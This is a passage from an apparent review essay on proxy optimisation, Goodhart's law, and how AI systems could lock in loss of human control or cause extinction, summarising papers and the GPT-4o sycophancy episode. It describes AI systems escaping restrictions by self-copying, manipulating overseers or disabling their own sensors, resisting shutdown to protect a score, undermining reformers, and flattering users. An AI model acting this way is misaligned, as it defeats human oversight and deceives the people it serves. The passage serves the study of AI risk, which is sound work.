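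These experiments are good evidence that proxies fail under strong optimisation, and in a fairly regular way. But the harm they measure is a worse answer to a prompt, as scored by another model. We can't infer from the curves what would happen with a system that searches over actions in the world.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How far the true value falls depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. A police chief can lower the crime count a few per cent by making the forms tedious, but if she controls the counting software, she can lower it as far as she likes. Errors are heavy-tailed when enormous ones like this are rare but not extremely rare or, more exactly, when the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$ as $x$ grows.

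El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution, where the error is the gap between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful.

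Developers commonly try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely. If the original model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there are models arbitrarily close to it with arbitrarily high average scores.

For example, suppose the original model's chance of producing an answer that scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. A second model copies it exactly, except that one time in 10,000 it gives an answer that scores above a million. The average score rises by about 100 or more, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.002. For comparison, picking the best of 60,000 answers in Gao and colleagues' experiment gave a divergence of about 10. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, the same behaviour would produce a divergence of about 100,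 and a penalty would easily prevent it.

The second model behaves like the original almost all the time, so it is about as useful despite its very high score. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The term sounds worse than the outcome it describes, since the true value ends up no better than if nobody had optimised. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty can make the true value grow without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound.

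To check which case applies in practice, they also scored 16,000 answers from a chat model with an open-source reward model. The scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. A search for strings that would fool the reward model found little to exploit. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. However, they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future rewards may have them.

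The assumption that error is independent of value is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to be false in practice. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post about the same model, calls the assumption implausible because people typically worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains. Independence also fails when the proxy and the things it leaves out compete for the same resources. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot raises the score by taking resources from things the person values, so she can end up far worse off than before the robot started.

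### An illustration with 100 units of resources

An example with invented numbers shows the conditions under which humans would die in a model of this kind. AI systems run an economy with 100 units of resources. Humans need 10 units to survive and would take 40 if they could still choose. The systems turn each unit that humans don't get into one unit of output.

If a proxy counts only output, a strong optimiser gives humans no resources, because any resources spent on them would lower the score. Humans then die, even though the proxy doesn't refer to them.

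Now let living people add $v$ points that the systems could not get otherwise, perhaps because the proxy also counts sales and good ratings, which people supply. If humans receive $h$ units, the score is

$$S(h)=\begin{cases}100-h & \text{if } h<10\\ 100-h+v & \text{if } h\ge 10\end{cases}$$

The systems will choose either 0 or 10. Anything in between is wasted on people who die anyway, and anything above 10 adds nothing to the score. Keeping people alive scores $90+v$ and letting them die scores 100, so humans get exactly 10 units when $v$ exceeds 10, and 0 otherwise. (At exactly 10 the options tie, and a system that cares only about the score is indifferent.)

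When $v$ is 15, keeping people alive scores 105 points and letting them die scores 100, so they are kept alive. They live on a quarter of what they would have chosen and can do nothing about it, which is curtailment. Then machines learn to write ratings and place orders that the proxy counts just like human ones. This reduces $v$, the points that only living people can supply, to 5. Keeping people alive now scores 95 against 100, so the outcome changes from curtailment to extinction even though the proxy is the same.

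People can't foresee this from their share of resources, which stays at 10 units as $v$ falls from 15 to 11 and drops to zero when $v$ falls from 11 to 9. A long period in which AI systems supported humans would therefore be weak evidence that the support would last.

The example assumes that the systems find the best-scoring allocation, that nobody can stop them, and that 10 units are enough to matter, which they might not be in a much larger economy.

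### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) defines "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The hypothesis allows exceptions, presumably including a goal of switching off at once or a perfect statement of human values.

They call this the weak version because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. It can be written as follows, with $G$ for a goal and $O$ for an amount of optimisation:

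$$\text{for virtually every } G \text{ there is an } O \text{ such that pursuing } G \text{ with } O \text{ causes extinction}$$

In a stronger, uniform version of the claim, a single amount of optimisation is deadly for virtually every goal, whereas in the weak version the deadly amount can differ from goal to goal. If only the weak version is true, a better proxy might tolerate much more optimisation, and developers could stay safe by improving proxies faster than they increase the pressure. Under the uniform version, almost no improvement would be enough once optimisation passed a certain level. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a system would need to know how much optimisation each goal can bear, but nobody has a quantitative version of the claim that would specify this.

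Kovarik and colleagues present the following argument for the weak version as representative, but do not endorse it. People cannot state their values perfectly, because concepts such as "human" and "being alive" are hard to ground in physics. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. Extreme disruption would kill humans, who depend on their bodies and environment, and the AI might also remove them early because they would object. Restrictions on the AI would fail if it were powerful enough.

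One illustration of the last step is a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could promise to put someone in charge of the Earth in return for help, or upload a copy of itself over the Wi-Fi. It could damage its own cameras so that it can't see the chalk. It might also discover a previously unknown way to manipulate its overseer.

Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a formal model would have to contain to help evaluate this argument. They compare the task to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot settle that dispute, however precise it is. They identify five necessary conditions for a useful model and give examples of environments that fail them.

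| What the model must have | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Things humans care about consist of smaller parts and are not basic labels | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can alter or dismantle nearly everything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe |
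| The agent has some way around restrictions | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |
| Its designers aimed mainly for accuracy | Chess, used as a metaphor for medieval war |

To meet the fourth condition, a model needs at least one of several features, such as other agents that respond flexibly to what the AI does, or an AI that can copy itself. For a rigorous proof, the model must also be simple enough for experts to find strategies and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets all five conditions but is too complex for such a proof.

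By these standards, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem cannot settle the question. Its attributes are basic labels, and none of its states represents extinction. The 100-unit example includes extinction only because it assumes that people need 10 units to survive, and its AI systems have no restrictions to get around. Both can show that an argument is coherent, but they are not evidence about the real world.

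Kovarik and colleagues deliberately define the hypothesis loosely and remain agnostic about whether it is true. Each condition makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that met them all might be too complex for proofs, and experiments might require building the dangerous systems. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to establish whether AI poses a risk of extinction, though they hope that researchers can break the problem into parts and study those separately. If they are right, the lack of a proof that AI would cause extinction gives little reassurance, but people who expect extinction cannot claim the support of a theorem either.

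### Whether human survival is a narrow target

In a comment on Clarke's post, Hobson argues informally that an AI pursuing a simple goal would eventually wipe out humanity. He thinks human existence is a very specific state of the world, which would come about only if an AI were optimising for it. On his view, most easily measured goals eventually lead to a universe filled with whatever scores best, such as microscopic smiley faces. An AI that reduces crime could start with education, then remove lead pollution, and end by rewiring people's brains so that they always obey the law, and he sees no sharp line between these steps. He exempts "intrinsically conservative" goals, which favour keeping the world roughly as it is.

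Although very few possible arrangements of matter contain living humans, developers don't choose proxies at random from all possible goals. They choose measures that correlate with human life, such as sales, ratings and crime reports. Optimisation also starts from a world with billions of people in it, and removing them may take effort. Hobson replies that the correlation depends on accidental details of how the world works now. If a proxy detects a rising stock market through television signals that report one, an AI could score higher with a giant transmitter and no audience. That seems right for extreme optimisation, but it leaves open how much optimisation it would take for the transmitter to score higher than a market that is really rising.

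Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result based on a similar idea. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. They point out that a robot acting at random would probably fall over and do no harm, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective would rearrange the world until it looked nothing like the present. They call performance catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold between the values of those two outcomes, so a catastrophe in their sense need not kill anyone.

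Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information about people's true preferences that a proxy must contain if a very capable agent is to optimise it safely. In slightly simplified notation, the number of bits is at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\times D(V,q)$$

Here $a$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. $V$ is the safety threshold, and $q$ is roughly the value that results from optimising a random objective. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V$ and $q$, and it grows as $q$ approaches zero. The factor $1/a$ appears because the designer must supply alternatives in case the best outcome is unattainable.

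Marklund and colleagues think the total would be prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But with a threshold of 0.5, a $q$ of 0.01 and a one-in-a-million chance of attaining any particular outcome, the theorem requires only about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. (This is a minimum, so a proxy with that much information could still be unsafe.) The theorem would require terabytes only if good outcomes were astronomically rare, or any particular outcome astronomically hard to attain. It makes the narrow-target argument precise, but doesn't give people who doubt that the target is so narrow a reason to change their minds.

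The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the number of bits would stay very large. Their model still allows no learning from one group to another. A system that has learned that people object to deaths by poisoning could probably infer that they also object to deaths by drowning, and inferences like this would reduce how much the designer has to specify.

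### Limited optimisation and proxies that include people

These arguments are all strongest when optimisation is extreme, so an obvious response is to stop well short of that. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts on the extinction hypothesis, notes that someone can accept a version of the law and still be sceptical about AI risk because they expect sufficiently hard optimisation to be unreachable in practice. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that, under a mild condition, however little information a designer can supply, some proxy optimised to some level does better than an uninformed policy. So moderately strong optimisation can be both safe and useful.

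Their proof shows that this level exists but not how to find it. Holding a system back also reduces what it produces, and part of the appeal of superintelligence is that it might do what nobody knows how to do. In Christiano's account, companies and states that hold back lose to competitors that don't. Designers usually restrain optimisation by limiting KL divergence, but this doesn't limit the consequences. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny but well-aimed change to a model could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

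Another response is that proxies often depend on humans. A company that makes money by selling to people has a reason to keep its customers alive, and an AI system trained on human approval needs people to give that approval. This is the case in which $v$ exceeds 10, and it protects people better than a vague hope that AI systems will be kind, but only while people are the most efficient source of whatever the proxy measures. Automation is an attempt to find more efficient ones. Some deployed systems have learned to exploit their scoring, and a system that learns to give itself good ratings no longer needs human raters.

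Developers could instead put survival into the proxy itself. In the 100-unit example, a large enough reward for living people secures their 10 units no matter how well machines can write ratings. Christiano thought in 2019 that people could probably manage this, but Kovarik and colleagues begin their argument by denying it. In one of their examples, an AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans finds that microscopic pictures of them satisfy its instructions better. Hobson imagines a cancer-curing system that kills everybody so that nobody gets cancer.

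These examples are somewhat contrived. Current language models can tell a person from a picture of one, and the concept of a living human is probably easier to teach than that of a good life. If so, developers may find extinction much easier to prevent than curtailment. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, adding survival to the proxy protects only survival. Freedom, friendship and anything else the designers left out still fall to their minimum, and the people who remain live on 10 units when they would have chosen 40.

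## Permanent loss of control with humans still alive

The people in the 100-unit example live on 10 units for good only if they can never change the proxy. A society that could still change it presumably would. The case for curtailment therefore depends less on how badly proxies fail than on whether people lose the ability to replace them. It has five premises:

1. AI systems that optimise proxies come to run most of the economy and of government.
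2. Under that much optimisation pressure, the proxies stop tracking what people want.
3. People do not correct the proxies while they still can.
4. From some point on they cannot correct them, and they never regain the ability.
5. The resulting world holds only a small part of the value that the future could have had.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply a permanent loss of control, and adding premise 5 implies curtailment. The experiments on reward models give some support to premise 2. Critics have mostly disputed the claims about correction, because people have corrected bad proxies many times before.

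### How people have corrected proxies so far

Companies maximise profit, which doesn't include the harm their pollution does to other people. But governments tax and forbid pollution, so the air is much cleaner than it would otherwise be. YouTube's recommendation system first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback.

In an older example, the mathematician George Dantzig planned his own diet using the simplex algorithm, an efficient method he had invented for solving many kinds of optimisation problems. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the options, and the next answer was 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post from the end of the 2010s by the pseudonymous user grue_slinky, uses this story to argue against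 Christiano that people apply a new tool as widely as they can, soon notice where it fails, and stop, usually without much harm.

grue_slinky had two further objections. Machine learning was already in wide use, so Christiano's failures should have begun to show, and grue_slinky saw no particular evidence of them. It was also unclear why measurability was the limitation to worry about. Machine learning needed huge datasets too, and was weak at causal reasoning, and one could tell a story of failure about either.

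Commenters answered that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could ignore, whereas the systems Christiano describes act with some autonomy. One commenter thought the story applies only when AI is responsible for perhaps 90% of the economy, which has no real historical precedent. The same commenter expected machine learning to overcome its other limitations eventually, but thought measurability was the most likely to remain. These are reasonable replies, but the 90% threshold makes the argument hard to test in advance. Anyone who dismisses smaller failures that people fix as evidence against the argument can't give much weight to smaller failures that people miss.

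### Why correction might fail with AI

The alignment researcher Neel Nanda gives three reasons why correction might work less well with AI: pace, comprehensibility and lock-in.

The pace of change matters because people need time to notice a harm, agree about it and act. Governments have struggled to regulate social media and drones, and AI could change faster than either. Christiano says in *What failure looks like* that the problems are worse where progress is relatively fast. Clarke is less sure, but suspects that faster change is worse on balance, since institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. With very fast change, the first warning may also come too late. But very slow change produces no warning that anyone heeds, and climate change might have alarmed people into acting together if it had happened faster.

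The second reason is comprehensibility, or whether people can see what a system is doing and why. Smoking took a long time to discredit because lung cancer appears decades later and only in some smokers. Evidence against a proxy might be similarly weak because the inner workings of AI systems are hard to read. In a comment on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah objected that machine learning systems are far easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people with them need not make society more opaque. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that we can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to learn why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post. Much depends on whether AI systems replace individual workers or whole institutions. Clarke had been imagining that they would replace institutions, but conceded that Christiano's story sounds more like one in which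 they replace workers.

By lock-in, Nanda means that a harmful technology may be too useful to give up. People know what carbon dioxide does to the climate, but they still burn fossil fuels because their economies depend on them. He doesn't think the three reasons are conclusive, and finds it highly unclear whether proxy failures would lead to an existential catastrophe at all.

### A proxy failure that OpenAI reversed in days

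In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, each of which looked beneficial alone. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

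The checks before release did not stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, and it released the model based on the positive results. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

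OpenAI noticed a proxy failure in a very widely used product and reversed it within a week. The failure was real, which partly answers grue_slinky's request for evidence, but it did not last, which supports the Dantzig story. However, all three of Nanda's factors were favourable. Within days, anyone who used the product could see the harm in plain English. OpenAI still had the old version, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on the new one. The model also did nothing to prevent its own replacement. If the same signal had made the model slightly worse, over several years, at telling people things they didn't want to hear, it is much less clear that anyone would have noticed. Nobody writes post-mortems of failures that go unnoticed, so a list of known cases will make correction look more reliable than it is.

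In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy. It is surely a better target than a thumbs-up, but it could fail later, as similar repairs do in Christiano's 2021 story.

### Five mechanisms of lock-in

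Clarke's five mechanisms describe in more detail what could stand between noticing a bad proxy and fixing it.

*Short-term incentives.* Whoever gives up a proxy that works in the short term is at a disadvantage to those who keep it. Clarke's example is a US police department that uses predictive software biased against people of colour. A chief who sees the problem could hire staff to think it through, but reported crime would probably rise and her career would suffer. She would benefit if every department gave up the software, but would be worse off giving it up alone. Shah questioned the example, saying that if the software also lowers crime and costs, it isn't obvious that people who considered the long-term effects would reject it. Clarke accepted this, but added that each use of the software makes it more entrenched and sets a precedent for others.

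Some influential people profit from the proxies and will work to keep them through regulatory capture. Facebook, for example, knew about its problems with user data and misinformation in the 2016 election, but still spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 as regulators tried to bring in new rules.

People in Christiano's story disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Clarke adds that leaving things alone is easier to defend, because its supporters can point to rising numbers while its opponents have only a vague sense that life could be better. A small example is OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic model, when it gave good test results more weight than the testers' feeling that something was off.

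*Dependency.* If researchers found that electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse, Clarke expects that some people would look for ways to modify the grid and others would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would turn the power off. A society that relied on AI systems for medicine, law and business would be in a similar position, and it would also have closed most of its medical and law schools to save money, making it harder to stop using AI. Christiano made the related point on AXRP that if delegating work to AI is very efficient and there is no comparable alternative, people who dislike the results have no good way to opt out.

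The systems could themselves prevent people from regaining control. Systems that optimise reported safety, health and satisfaction will make those figures look excellent, so people may not realise that anything is wrong. A system that has lowered the number of complaints also has a reason to resist being switched off, because the number would probably rise without it.

How far the resistance would go depends on how general the systems are. Clarke imagines an automated police service whose only goal is few complaints by the end of the day. It would gain nothing from an advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system with longer-term goals could divide a reform movement, undermine its leaders or cut the funding for better AI. Clarke thinks people would have better prospects with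 narrow systems. But Vanessa Kosoy replied that companies and armies gain a great deal from systems that can plan over long periods in the open world, so competition will push developers towards general ones.

Short-term incentives, capture and ambiguity can only delay a fix, since each would disappear if enough people agreed that the proxies were harmful. Clarke separates dependency and opposition from these as the two mechanisms that might make the loss permanent, and Shah agreed that they matter most. Dependency also seems to me only to delay a fix. It makes the fix painful, perhaps disastrously so, but a determined enough society can reopen its medical schools and wait a generation for doctors. Clarke himself at one point treats dependency as the fourth obstacle that people might overcome with some sacrifice. That leaves opposition by the systems as the only mechanism that could plainly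 stop a determined majority.

### Three precedents

Clarke tests the mechanisms on three historical cases.

With climate change, incentives, capture and ambiguity have all delayed action. A power company that gave up fossil fuels on its own would have lost out to those that didn't. Five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying the European Union. It took until the 1990s for scientists to reach a consensus that human emissions were contributing to climate change. Clarke notes that the damage is irreversible because the climate system changes physically and would stay changed even if everyone then behaved perfectly. People still have the power to stop emitting. The case therefore supports premise 3, that people may act too late, but provides little evidence about premise 4.

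The agricultural revolution lasted much longer. Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a less varied diet, though researchers dispute some of the evidence from skeletons. Farming spread anyway, because farmers could feed larger populations and displaced the foragers around them. After some generations, a farming community had too many people to feed by hunting and had lost many of the necessary skills. Incentives and dependency were enough to keep a harmful change in place for millennia. But people were still making the decisions, at least collectively, and the economy still depended on them. Their descendants went on to change almost everything about how they lived, which a society that had lost control could not do.

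The colonisation of New Zealand is the closest historical match to this kind of loss of control. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but for Māori collectively the result was a disaster. Trade at first made Māori better off, and around 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future, and Māori values have been only one of many influences on it ever since.

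Shah thought this was quite similar to how he would expect such a failure to happen. It follows Christiano's sequence closely, including the early period when everybody seems to gain. But the British were not a tool that Māori had made and could redesign. They arrived with their own purposes, backed by a growing colony, and deliberately took power when trade stopped serving those purposes. The case shows how a power-seeking newcomer can exploit incentives and ambiguity, but it is disputed whether systems that merely optimise proxies would behave like one.

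All three precedents also have a selection problem, because Clarke looked for cases where the mechanisms had worked. He suggests searching for cases where they failed and calls his own evidence far from decisive.

### Whether permanence requires power-seeking

A commenter on Nanda's overview argued that none of Clarke's five mechanisms would plausibly turn bad proxies into a permanent catastrophe unless the AI systems also sought power. This is probably the most important objection to the curtailment argument.

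Short-term incentives and ambiguity cause trouble now, but we have no reason to expect them to be much worse in several hundred years, so they don't explain why a problem would be permanent. Capture is a worry about companies with bad values, which solving alignment would not fix. Dependency explains why society might be unable to give up AI, but not why it couldn't fix it. For example, banning social media would be very hard, but YouTube changed its recommendation system without much difficulty. Opposition by the systems does explain permanence, but the commenter counted it as power-seeking. On this view, the failure of proxies is only one way for power-seeking systems to come about, not a separate danger.

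Christiano agreed that the catastrophic versions of the proxy problem are a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the problem becomes permanent. Without power-seeking, he expected a milder outcome in which people might be unable to use AI for hard problems that lack quick feedback, such as improving government. He called this a missed opportunity and compared it to the failures of the education system.

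Some arithmetic helps to explain why permanence is so demanding. Suppose people have a fixed chance $q$ of regaining control in any given year. The probability that they are still without it after $t$ years is

$$(1-q)^t$$

If $q$ is 1%, this probability falls below 1% after 500 years. For the loss to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, $q$ would have to be less than about one in 1.4 million. Lobbying, confusion and closed medical schools could plausibly keep $q$ as low as 1%, but they seem unlikely to keep it near one in a million unless something actively prevents recovery.

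The objection does not fully address one form of opposition. A system that improves the official figures so well that nobody sees a problem may just be doing its job, rather than gaining or keeping influence for later use. In replying to the point about dependency, the commenter assumes that people can still identify problems with the AI, but they would lose that ability. Several recent papers describe roughly this kind of lock-in, where correction meets no resistance because nobody attempts it.

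The most precise is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which models people and AI systems that learn from each other's reported beliefs. Someone tells a chatbot what she thinks, the chatbot learns from her and repeats it to others, and everyone counts the echo as fresh evidence. The paper proves that if this loop amplifies itself, at least one participant is certain never to converge on the truth. Suppose 100 people exchange beliefs with an AI but not directly with each other. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights that the people and the AI give to each other's reports, the loop amplifies itself when

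$$10\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}>1$$

Weights above 0.1 on both sides are enough to create the trap, so even fairly sceptical people could fall into it. However, real people sometimes realise that they are counting the same evidence twice, while the participants in the model never do. The paper also notes that other forces pull beliefs back towards the truth, but does not determine how these interact with the loop.

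*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar loop for values, in which institutions shape users, users shape the AI, and the AI shapes institutions. This loop slows change in a society's norms, and the effect is stronger when it reaches people with many connections. But the norms still change, so the paper supports at most a long delay in moral change.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) claims that the loss of control could be irreversible. It argues that AI systems that select news for attention pull governments from one crisis to the next, and that people who can forecast slow-moving risks leave because nobody lets them finish their work. Once an institution's capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it would mean spending money that would earn more in AI, so rational institutions would never do it. This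 argument is speculative, and its last step holds only while institutions judge the investment by immediate returns. A government that valued its independence for its own sake could choose to rebuild despite the lower return.

Historians of technology know many milder cases of lock-in. Citing earlier work on path dependence, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that lock-in often comes less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, routines, the difficulty of coordinating a change, and even small accidents. Such a choice can survive without anyone defending it, but only until someone finds it worthwhile to escape.

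So the objection mostly succeeds, but a long delay can be enough to cause a permanent loss if something irreversible happens before people act, as with the climate. The AI systems might do physical damage that nobody can repair, or send probes to other stars in so many directions that no one could ever coordinate them all again. Either could happen without the systems resisting correction, and correcting them afterwards would not undo the loss.

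### What could make a lock-in last for ages

Every regime meant to last forever has failed so far. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and claim that with it, institutions could feasibly pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

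They first explain why past regimes ended. Foreign powers defeated some, as the Allies ended Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich after twelve years. Leaders grew old and died, and their successors had different ideas. New technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or officials changed sides. But a world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems don't age, and an army of AI systems that shared the regime's goals would not mutiny.

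The next step is to preserve the goals. Written constitutions are too brief to settle every new question, but an institution could store whole artificial minds that understood its aims and could judge new cases. Copying protects the stored data from decay. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of eleven will be wrong less than once in two billion. Keeping the copies in many places guards against local disasters.

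Goals might still drift as AI systems learn. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about preventing this, but suggest several protections. An institution could restart an AI from its original state whenever a hard decision arose, or let many systems with different experience vote. As a last resort, it could forbid any line of thought that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. An institution that already had uncontested economic and military power could also watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rival from emerging. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

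The institution wouldn't need all this at the start. Suppose people have a 10% chance of regaining control in the first century, and the chance halves in each later century as the institution learns to protect itself. Their chance of ever regaining control is then only about 19%. The annual chance in the earlier formula could fall in this way until it was low enough for a loss to be permanent.

Finnveden and colleagues discuss what is feasible, not what is likely, and they mostly consider institutions whose AI systems are aligned with somebody's intentions. Christiano's world, with millions of systems pursuing different bad proxies and nobody designing them for stability, could be much less stable than a single regime. But humans could remain powerless while those systems competed and their goals changed. Permanent loss of control therefore doesn't require any particular goal to be permanent,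 only that whoever holds power keeps humans from taking it back. A proxy optimiser that protects its score has a motive to do this, and *AGI and Lock-in* explains how it might have the means.

Human ambition could also lead to lock-in, even if no proxy failed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime might use AI for surveillance and lie detection, make commitments that nobody can later break, or write a constitution for an extremely long-lasting world government. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post, discusses coups by people who control AI systems with secret loyalties.

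### How bad the locked-in world would be

Premise 5, that little of the future's value would be left, is also uncertain. Clarke lists four possibilities, from worst to best. He uses "cosmic endowment" to mean all the resources in space that a civilisation descended from ours could ever reach.

| Compared with today | What happens to people | Curtailment? |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | They become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out | No, this is extinction |
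| Worse | They have no disease or ageing, but no real freedom either, and live in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds | Yes |
| Better | Their values are one force among many, and they can use 1% of the cosmic endowment | Yes, if value grows roughly in line with resources |
| Much better | They corrected the proxies along the way and live fairly worthwhile lives, but use less than the full endowment | Probably not |

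Clarke thinks that Christiano had the third possibility in mind, but sees no clear reason why it should be the most likely. It is also the hardest to classify. A commenter on grue_slinky's post imagined a world where everyone alive leads a great life, with love and justice, yet humanity has lost over 99% of its future's potential value. The commenter had described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and all of them instead pictured a world where daily life was worse than it is now. Someone who thinks that a few billion good lives are most of what matters would not call the commenter's world a catastrophe.

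Evidence from existing proxies doesn't settle which possibility is most likely. CompStat, a system that tracks crime and helps decide promotions in US police departments, at first made cities much safer. Later it led officers to misreport crimes and to target people who resembled known offenders. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke thinks it plausible that the pressure to meet these targets did more harm than good. Academics also work under a crude measure, the number of papers they publish, but they still do a great deal of valuable research. Common sense and some checks and balances limit the damage in human institutions, and it isn't obvious that AI systems would have either.

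In the worst of the four possibilities, the loss of control ends in human extinction. Clarke compares this to insect extinctions in our world, which usually happen without anyone intending them.

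## Extinction as a side effect

Clarke's comparison with insects describes how humans could die out even if no AI system wanted them dead. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat has nothing against the dragonflies there, but they can't live in a wheat field. AI systems with permanent control and proxies that left humans out might change the Earth in a similar way. Some writers expect industry to ruin the air, water and land that people depend on. Others expect people to become unable to buy what they need to live.

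### The Production Web

The best-known environmental story is the Production Web, from AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies start selling software that advises managers, who find that they can let it run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside the web, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

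Each company's objective is a proxy, roughly to maximise production in its sector. This description is only approximate because what the software pursues depends on opaque networks that developers tuned on whatever made businesses productive in the early days. People benefit greatly for a long time because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies stop using human banks, which are too slow, so auditors have no paper trail to follow. Nobody can prove harm in court while consumers are getting such good prices. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

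By the time everybody agrees that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone. Resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, gradually run out or become unusable until nobody can survive.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but this is impossible without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. A fast version, in which several AI systems become superintelligent within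 months and divide the Earth between them, ends the same way.

Critch argues that the outcome doesn't depend on who takes which step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so it hardly matters who is in front. In the Production Web, competitive pressure to produce similarly keeps the process going in the same direction. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough, and that people would also need to reduce the competition.

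The story describes how people lose control in much more detail than how they die, which it covers in a single sentence at the end. That sentence relies on the assumptions that nobody protects the farmland and water and that losing them would kill people everywhere. Critics have disputed both.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

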